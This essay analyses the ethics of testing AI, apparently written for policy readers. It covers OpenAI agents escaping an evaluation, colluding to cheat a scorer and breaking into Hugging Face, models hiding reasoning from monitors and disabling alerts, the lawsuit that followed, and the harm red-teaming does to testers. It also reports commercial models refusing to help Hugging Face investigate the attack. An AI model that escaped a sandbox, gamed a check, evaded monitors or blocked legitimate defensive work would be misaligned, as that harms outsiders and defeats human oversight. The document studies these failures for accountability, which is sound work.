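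A company can make it easier for staff to refuse by starting with volunteers and not telling managers who declined. It could also check after a year whether those who declined had received fewer promotions. To protect everyone else in the building, it has to limit what the model can access.

### Those who decide and those who use

When a model misbehaves, the engineer who notices usually needs an executive to withdraw it from the whole company, and that executive probably wasn't watching. Testing on staff first gives the executive a reason to be careful only if she is exposed to the risks herself or hears promptly from those who are.

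Executives may not need to use every model. They have to weigh many people's reports, and regular users may be too fond of a tool to judge it fairly. OpenAI's leaders did act on the long-running model's faults, even though it was popular and useful. But information didn't always reach the right people. In late May, a team at the company saw early signs of the behaviour that ended in July with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those signs were.

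One of OpenAI's fixes lets users review a session the monitor has paused and resume it if the alarm was false. This is sensible if only the user's own files are at stake. But she wants the job finished and is tired of false alarms, so if the model's next step could affect a colleague or someone outside the company, another person should decide, preferably one who doesn't need the result.

### Getting used to bad behaviour

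People who work with a faulty system every day may stop seeing its faults as a reason to act. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but thought its report showed no sense of how serious the matter was. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote. He thought OpenAI now expects its models to try to escape their sandboxes and relies mainly on catching them.

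He also doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause. The second incident supports him, because a model that describes in its output how it is working around a security check hasn't simply forgotten the check. He thinks gradual deployment works if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem. If it only patches each failure, each new model will find unpatched gaps.

OpenAI could answer that it did more than patch, since it trained the model as well as monitoring it. It reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. That may be true, but the replay can't confirm it, because it measured how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and thezvi wants to know how often the model attempts them. If a model makes 1,000 attempts a month and the monitor catches 99%, ten get through. If better training cuts the attempts to 50, only five get through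 even if the monitor catches just 90%. If a company published both the number of attempts and the catch rate, outsiders could judge whether the model was attempting fewer unwanted actions.

Familiarity has benefits too. Someone who has watched fifty near misses knows better than a newcomer where the next one will probably come from, and an automated monitor doesn't get bored, as Uber's safety driver may have. OpenAI's pause is also evidence that its staff could still be alarmed. But the company says it made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less. It has a good reason, since too many false alarms would teach people to ignore them, but Uber also had a reason for removing the second operator from its cars when things were going well. A month without incidents proves little, so it would be safer to test a looser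 version of a safeguard deliberately before adopting it.

### When the harm gets out

Transformer compares ordinary internal testing to a carmaker's employees driving overpowered trucks around a closed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication that internal use of AI is more like a test flight in which the plane falls on people who weren't on board.

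The contest entry was a harmless example of this, but a fault can also leave the company in less visible ways. AI developers use their internal models to write code and to help build and monitor the next model. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to this kind of coding a hundredfold in six months. If an internal model spoils an experiment or hides an awkward result, the fault can end up in a product that millions of people use, even if the internal model itself is never released. Employees may also have access to versions without the public product's safeguards, which a dishonest insider could misuse.

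Having staff use a model before the public does still makes sense, because a model that gets out of its sandbox while a few hundred employees are using it might do so far more often with millions of users. But this order reduces the risk to outsiders only if the company contains the model, and internal versions can be less restricted than anything the public gets.

The defence also depends on the company's ability to stop a test in time. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for a second time, after its agents had again got out of an isolated environment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company's improvements after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But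 the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The long-running model had needed about an hour to get its contest entry out, so a developer that takes more than twice that long to act on an alarm can't promise outsiders that it will stop a test before it reaches them.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then it had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

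### Keeping a model inside for good

AI companies normally use a model internally before releasing it. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly discussing whether internal use should be the last step. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, while some insiders believed the control problems could be solved.

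The sources also said that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, this weakens one of the best reasons for builders to be the first users. The long-running model's messages to its user stated that it was getting around a check. Employees would learn much less from a model that did the same thing but whose messages described it as routine work.

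Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would put profit before safety. This fits the worry that the people who make decisions about a system seldom use it. The sources withheld their names, which suggests that at least some expected speaking openly to harm them, though they may also have had confidentiality agreements.

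The report warrants some caution because it gives no figure beyond "many employees", outsiders can't check what its unnamed sources have seen, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Congressman Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees. Sworn testimony would be better evidence. One named source, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, lends the report some support. He had earlier told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably behave as intended.

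An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

Keeping a model inside the company permanently would also change who gains from the risk. When staff test a model before its release, outsiders run some risk during the test but can expect a safer product afterwards. If the release never comes, the company keeps the research tool, and outsiders still face any harm that spreads beyond it. They would have no say in the risk and little to gain from it, which is one of the two most problematic arrangements under Hansson's method. Business Today, summarising the Axios report, describes a proposal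 to offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the models' full capabilities. That would give outsiders some benefit in return for the risk, but they would still have no say in it.

The reply from those who wanted to stop training was consistent, because a model that is never trained can't escape from a laboratory. But stopping would also give up whatever the model could have done for medicine or science, and another developer might train a similar one. Whether or not training should stop, a company that keeps a dangerous model in-house is choosing to run a risk, and that choice needs as much justification as a release.

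### What a company can take on itself

When an internal model wastes an engineer's week or damages the company's own systems, the company that chose to test it bears most of the loss. OpenAI later disclosed several such incidents. Inc. Russia reports that one internal model got into a company server used to design chips while it was being evaluated, and that another copied source code out of a protected environment during training. OpenAI is the only source for both. The incidents were serious, but it is right that OpenAI's property was at risk before anyone else's.

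Staff who use a model first can also spare customers the faults that skilled people are likely to find by giving it long and difficult work. OpenAI's long-running model had several such faults that customers did not have to discover. A developer would therefore need a very good reason to give such a model to customers without using it internally first.

Once a model has harmed someone outside the company, the company can't take on that loss itself, and it may not be able to pay for a very large one. In such cases, having employees use the model first protects nobody, and outsiders depend on how well the company limits the model's reach and how quickly it can shut the model down. Before staff start using a model that could do such harm, someone who gains nothing from the test should check both and have the power to block it.

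Outsiders also need to hear about failures early enough to act on them. Transformer estimates that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks before publicly disclosing how the contest entry came about. Other companies were testing persistent models during that time and could have used the warning. A short public note on the day OpenAI closed the entry would also have let the contestants decide whether to build on it.

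## Outsiders harmed by laboratory tests: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself, usually using a computer. Hugging Face had no part in the test and didn't know about it. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use and that OpenAI never meant to release.

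### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, as it explained on 21 July when it first acknowledged its role (OpenAI, 2026). There is a good reason to test this way, since a developer that measured a model only with its safeguards on would underestimate what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing the safeguards.

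Turning the safeguards off also made the test more dangerous. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product. So 10,000 test runs without those protections might produce as many attempted break-ins as a million runs with them. OpenAI also had an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but didn't run it on these evaluations. In July, the company was watching most of its ordinary coding agents more closely than agents it had deliberately made less restrained. It estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

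The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Redwood's investigator, Greenblatt (2026), adds that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to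 pass.

Part of the danger came from the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out on its own, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, and that agent could then tell the rest. With a first batch of ten agents, the chance would have been about 1%. But a batch that small would probably have revealed no problems, so its success would be a poor reason to go on to 1,200 agents without a monitor.

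### What happened to Hugging Face

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, such as the keys its services use to identify themselves. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later described a somewhat more serious breach, in which the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal messaging system, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

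Most of the harm seems to have been the extra work the break-in caused. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Its staff worked around the clock. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. If 100,000 users spent ten minutes each on this, they lost nearly 17,000 hours in total, or more than eight years of full-time work, but none of them is likely to seek compensation from OpenAI for so small an individual loss.

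OpenAI had switched off safeguards for its test, but similar safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's defence. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own machines.

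Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This may make the incident less frightening in retrospect, but it couldn't have saved Hugging Face much work at the time. The company didn't know who was running the agents and had to assume that the attacker meant to use whatever it had taken.

### Who noticed first

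| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage inside OpenAI, which opens a security investigation and makes repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access during the restarted evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
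| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, with the attacker still unknown |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and stopped it without OpenAI's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI then learned that it was responsible. After its own investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. California's Attorney General says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI says its own alert came first.

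OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly, within about a day of making the connection, but this was nine or ten days after the break-in began and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in that time. A rule requiring developers to notify outsiders within a day of learning about a breach would therefore have made little difference here. It would have to come with a duty to look for breaches, because otherwise a company could delay notification by monitoring its tests badly.

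### Repairs, and the price of pausing

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, contributed to Hugging Face's investigation, and gave the company access to its programme for vetted cyber defenders. OpenAI did not mention any payment in its announcements of 21 July and 26 August. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. If he considers the matter settled, his view deserves some weight, but he can't settle it on behalf of his company's users.

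The company also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. When the monitor raises its most serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible, but it depends on a working shutdown, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

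OpenAI itself bore the cost and delay of pausing training. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 26 August it wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. The large run resumed two days later, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

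The pauses did not compensate Hugging Face, but they may have protected other outsiders from later harm. A company that expects to lose weeks of training after an escape also has a reason to prevent one. It is hard to tell how strong that reason is without knowing what the delay cost, and OpenAI had to pause again in September.

### Who gets to investigate

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing from the published report that was important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the outage on 4 July, so the investigators could explain how the agents behaved during the attack much better than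 why OpenAI hadn't stopped them earlier.

METR has since argued for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, which is a fair defence of the August report provided that a wider investigation follows.

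ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give METR and three other organisations access to some of its internal models and records. One of METR's two assessments will examine monitoring, the safeguard missing from the July test. This is an improvement, but OpenAI still chooses its assessors. By contrast, Uber couldn't limit the federal investigation into Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe to the week of the crash.

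### Other tests that reached outsiders

The table lists 2026 cases that affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. It separates those known to have happened during a test from one that California attributes to testing.

| Case | Was it a test? | Who was exposed | Notice and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contest entry, spring | Yes, an internal evaluation | Contestants in a public coding contest | OpenAI closed the entry quickly but took at least ten weeks to explain it publicly |
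| Outside accounts, July | Yes, the ExploitGym evaluation | Holders of four accounts on four services | OpenAI disclosed this on 28 July and was notifying the services |
| Anthropic's models, from April | Yes, cybersecurity evaluations with faulty settings | Three organisations; harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems | Anthropic made the breaches public on 30 July |
| Meta's models | Yes, according to ITPro, which blames faulty settings at a testing firm | Outside systems | Meta disclosed the problem itself |
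| Australian government websites, June | California alleges that it came from OpenAI's testing and development | The Australian government, and possibly people whose data it held | OpenAI says in general terms that it has notified affected organisations |

The details about Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest of those tests took place at least three months before Anthropic's announcement. The allegation about Australia appears in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which describes the data as non-public.

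An outside tester's environment can also fail. ITPro attributes the faulty settings behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the security firm Irregular. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as separate from incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

When two organisations run a test together, each may assume that the other has checked the barrier. They should agree beforehand who checks it, who can stop the test and who notifies anyone the test harms. Otherwise, an outsider with a damaged server could spend weeks finding out whom to contact. Van de Poel sets a similar condition, that responsibilities be clear before an experiment begins.

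### A test flight over other people's houses

Developers stage access to a model on the assumption that few people can be hurt while few people can use it. In July, OpenAI's research model harmed another company, Hugging Face, although no member of the public could use the model. Some argue that builders should be the first users of their own systems. OpenAI was, but its exposure to the risk did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI was harmed too, when the agents gained full control of one of its research clusters after the attack on Hugging Face.

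Steven Adler's comparison in Transformer to a test flight that crashes onto people who weren't passengers fits this case. US aviation rules protect people on the ground by allowing flight tests only over open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic. A developer testing an agent has no natural equivalent of open water, because every server on the internet belongs to someone. It has to create one by cutting the test off from outside networks, and then check that the separation holds.

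Unlike a falling plane, which hits whoever is underneath, the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold answers to the test. They also got into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using to run a similar evaluation. OpenAI could not have asked everyone on the internet for consent, but it could have worked out which companies were likely to store the answers and warned them. Hugging Face might then have watched its systems more closely that weekend, or known whom to call on the first day.

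In Hansson's terms, Hugging Face was exposed to risk without a say in the decision, and any benefit it might get from the test didn't require the attack. It did stand to gain from the evaluation, because companies need to know what AI attackers will soon be able to do, and OpenAI says that the incident showed such abilities to be real outside the laboratory. But Hugging Face could have learned this from a published report.

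### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

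The nuisance claim is the more unusual way to treat testing risk. The state argues that unsafe tests endanger any computer connected to the internet, not just Hugging Face's. It also argues, according to IBTimes UK, that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. If a court agrees, it could order OpenAI to change its tests without waiting for them to harm many people. OpenAI could answer that a risk spread over every computer in the world is tiny for each owner, much like the risk to each app user in Plan B. The state would then have to show that the combined risk is serious.

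#### Eighty losses of control

California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has written of "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

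These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an agent that briefly reaches a website it shouldn't is out of control but hasn't attacked anyone. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list showing what happened each time, outsiders can't tell how many people or organisations the cases affected. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide such a list and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office.

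#### Whether OpenAI could have known

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies in part that it had tested the environment and that the agents used previously unknown weaknesses. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI could not have predicted the particular route, but after May its staff had evidence that agents were getting out, and in July it resumed the evaluations after an incomplete repair. Douglas and colleagues hold that blame depends on what a party could reasonably have known. By that standard, OpenAI seems to deserve some blame, at least for what happened after 5 July. It concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

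The claim that OpenAI misled people is harder to judge. OpenAI has admitted that its monitor didn't run on the July evaluations, which is difficult to reconcile with the "constant oversight" that the state says it promised. Whether the promise was deceptive depends on what the company told the public and when, and no court has examined that yet.

#### What the state wants

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants a court order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments. Those are the two safeguards whose failure mattered most in July, but they may not be enough for later models. In October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging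 Face Hack* (2026). An order would have to require OpenAI to keep testing the monitor as well as to install it.

The state also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements or affected people separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it gained through unfair competition. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover the cost of its repairs.

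#### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out his company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the behaviour. He has a point about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. A rule for all developers would treat them more evenly than a lawsuit against one of them.

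But the reply doesn't do much to help OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If every major laboratory knows that agents can escape, each has more reason to contain them before a test. OpenAI could respond that it had no chance to learn from Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic disclosed them only after the break-in at Hugging Face. That is a good argument for requiring developers to tell one another about escapes promptly, including OpenAI, which took a long time to explain its contest entry.

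OpenAI and California also disagree about who should pay for protection. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki compared AI to cars. They wrote that society made cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, and should become resilient to AI in a similar way. In its complaint, California objects to making the public "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. The comparison with cars works better for a finished product than for a laboratory test, because people who pay for safer roads can also drive on them. Hugging Face got no such benefit from OpenAI's internal evaluation.

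#### Where the case stands

These remain allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, but that added no ruling or evidence. His suit is separate from those that eight other states filed on 14 October. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that those states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Those suits concern a public product, so a decision in them might have little bearing on laboratory tests.

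A coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition also asked the company to protect employees who report harmful conduct. Without these tests, OpenAI would know less about what its models could do before releasing them. Under the coalition's request, however, it could resume testing once it had shown that it could do so safely.

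### What state laws require before release

Three states have laws that cover a developer's internal use of its most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires outside audits starting in January 2028.

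According to Transformer, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on internal use. Both require a developer to describe how it assesses and manages the risk of a catastrophe from using its models internally. The developer must also review whether its precautions are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. In California, the largest developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

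Nothing in these laws requires a company's safety practices to "meet any minimum bar for quality", as Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer. A developer could write a plan to monitor only its coding agents, follow it and pass an Illinois audit, while running a test like ExploitGym without a monitor. New York may be able to do more, because its Department of Financial Services can issue regulations under the RAISE Act and could specify what the reports must contain.

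There is a case for starting with disclosure, because testing methods change quickly and a precaution required by law could easily be useless two years later. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the solution lies in measurement, monitoring, an engineering mentality and transparency. But California's quarterly reports give the public little transparency, because legislators dropped the bill's requirement to publish them after companies opposed it. A single adviser in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and has no power to make a company change anything.

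A basic standard could require a developer that turns off a model's safeguards for a test to monitor every run and to show beforehand that it can stop all runs within a set time. It need not prescribe the technology for doing so. OpenAI has already adopted much of this voluntarily, so it could hardly argue that the rule is impossible to follow. The rule would also have applied to the July evaluation, in which not every run was monitored.

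The laws' reporting rules have a similar gap. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, says the Hugging Face break-in seemingly wouldn't be reportable under any of the three laws. SB 53, for example, makes a loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt in July. It would be more useful to require a report after any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, sent to that outsider as well as to the state. One office could have read all the reports even if all 80 incidents that OpenAI reportedly admitted to had met that test.

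## Paid red-teamers and the harm the work does to them

Unlike Hugging Face, red-teamers know about the test and have agreed to take part. Their job is to make a model produce its worst output before the public does, and somebody has to read that output to know whether an attack worked.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a tester takes on the role of someone who wants to misuse the model, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker. She may first have to study how such people behave. She then invents a plan, tries it and judges how harmful the model's answer is. Sometimes she plays an innocent user instead, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice. The four researchers work at Microsoft, which has its own red teams, and their essay draws on earlier studies instead of new data.

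### Who does the work

Large AI companies have their own red teams, whose members usually have a salary and job security, and sometimes a counselling scheme. Like staff who are told to use an unreleased model, they may find it hard to refuse an assignment. Confidentiality agreements can also keep them from complaining in public.

Companies bring in outside experts for particular subjects. OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and "trust and safety", the field that handles abuse on online platforms. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies often reward such experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". (API credits are free use of the company's models.) A salaried professor can afford to accept those terms more easily than a freelancer.

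For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred crowd workers, who do small tasks for many clients over the internet, without special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Other companies use contractors supplied by outside firms, often overseas, where it is harder to find out who did the work and to enforce labour protections. Contractors often have no health insurance through the job.

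Volunteers have the least protection. Over 2,000 people attacked language models at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. They included novices and children, and relied on whatever support the organisers chose to provide. A volunteer and an employee may read equally disturbing answers, but only the employee is likely to have a counselling scheme or sick pay.

### The parallel with content moderation

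Social media companies faced a similar problem when they discovered what people were posting. They first had their own engineers and other employees judge posts, largely by gut feeling, and these employees often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. The companies came to rely on large numbers of moderators with insecure jobs. Some moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued. Most major platforms now offer mental health support and limit exposure to the worst material, but many were slow to do so. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat this history, since red-teamers deal with much the same material and the public knows little about their working conditions.

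Unlike moderators, who review material other people made, red-teamers have to think up harmful material themselves and get the model to produce it. One red-teamer's proposed motto for the job was "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." The work can lead to moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own moral code.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that taking an active part makes the work more harmful than watching. They cite studies in which veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after accounting for how much violence they had seen. Killing a person is very different from tricking a chatbot, so they also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical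 signs of stress, such as a racing heart, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The experiment makes it plausible that role-play with a machine can upset people, but it doesn't show that it causes lasting harm.

### Seventeen red-teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company testers, engineers, university researchers and a product manager. They recruited participants online and through other participants' contacts, then sorted the accounts into themes. Fifteen participants were men, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Interviews with so few people can show that something happens, but not how often.

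Several participants described red-teaming as low-status work. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One tester said his boss had hinted that the defenders should win because it would save trouble later. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. One participant said of his employer, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health".

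One of the two women said that the job of testing AI-generated pornography at her company had passed from men to women. Men who found it distressing moved to other work or left, and managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. If this one person's account of one workplace is accurate, the managers knew that the work was harming people and responded by giving it to those who seemed least likely to leave.

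Ren and colleagues also conclude that subtle harms to vulnerable users can go unnoticed until after release. Eleven participants said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Testers rarely consulted users and gave vague answers when the researchers asked whom they were protecting. One tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. Such a list would not reveal, for example, that a polite answer was dangerous to a suicidal teenager.

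The evidence that some harms appear only after release is weaker. The developers of a therapy chatbot had consulted psychologists, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI sent them standard psychological questionnaires. Some of these users were helping to test the product, so the developers may have learned of the problem before release. The researchers interviewed testers but didn't study any product after its release, so they can't tell how many harms the testing missed.

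### How much harm the work does

The best measurements come from a small experiment by Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

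Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average rating rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by the usual convention. Negative feelings increased about as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group's standing, though their own self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them.

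Most participants nevertheless said they would do it again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short. Several were proud of having exposed a fault that could hurt people like them. The work could still have harmed them, even if they were right about its value.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of insults aimed at the tester from the effect of reading harmful output in general. It had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of such testers, five bad reactions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The selection could have biased the result in either direction, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma but also looked for people whom the stereotype had hurt before.

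*AURA*, a study of people who do content work for AI, points to longer-lasting problems. According to a summary by Pendse and colleagues, red-teamers in the study reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger, and they felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. But Anthropic's crowd workers felt positive about their tasks. They may have had milder material or shorter assignments, or those who disliked the work may have stopped early.

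No study seems to have measured how common lasting harm is among red-teamers. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still described research on their mental health as limited. Employers could collect the figures, but they have a reason not to, because severe results would increase their legal liability.

In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another, so people don't have to invent the attacks, but somebody may still have to check the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports an experiment with no human participants, but its authors still had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. They say that people who review automated output face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers, though they didn't measure this.

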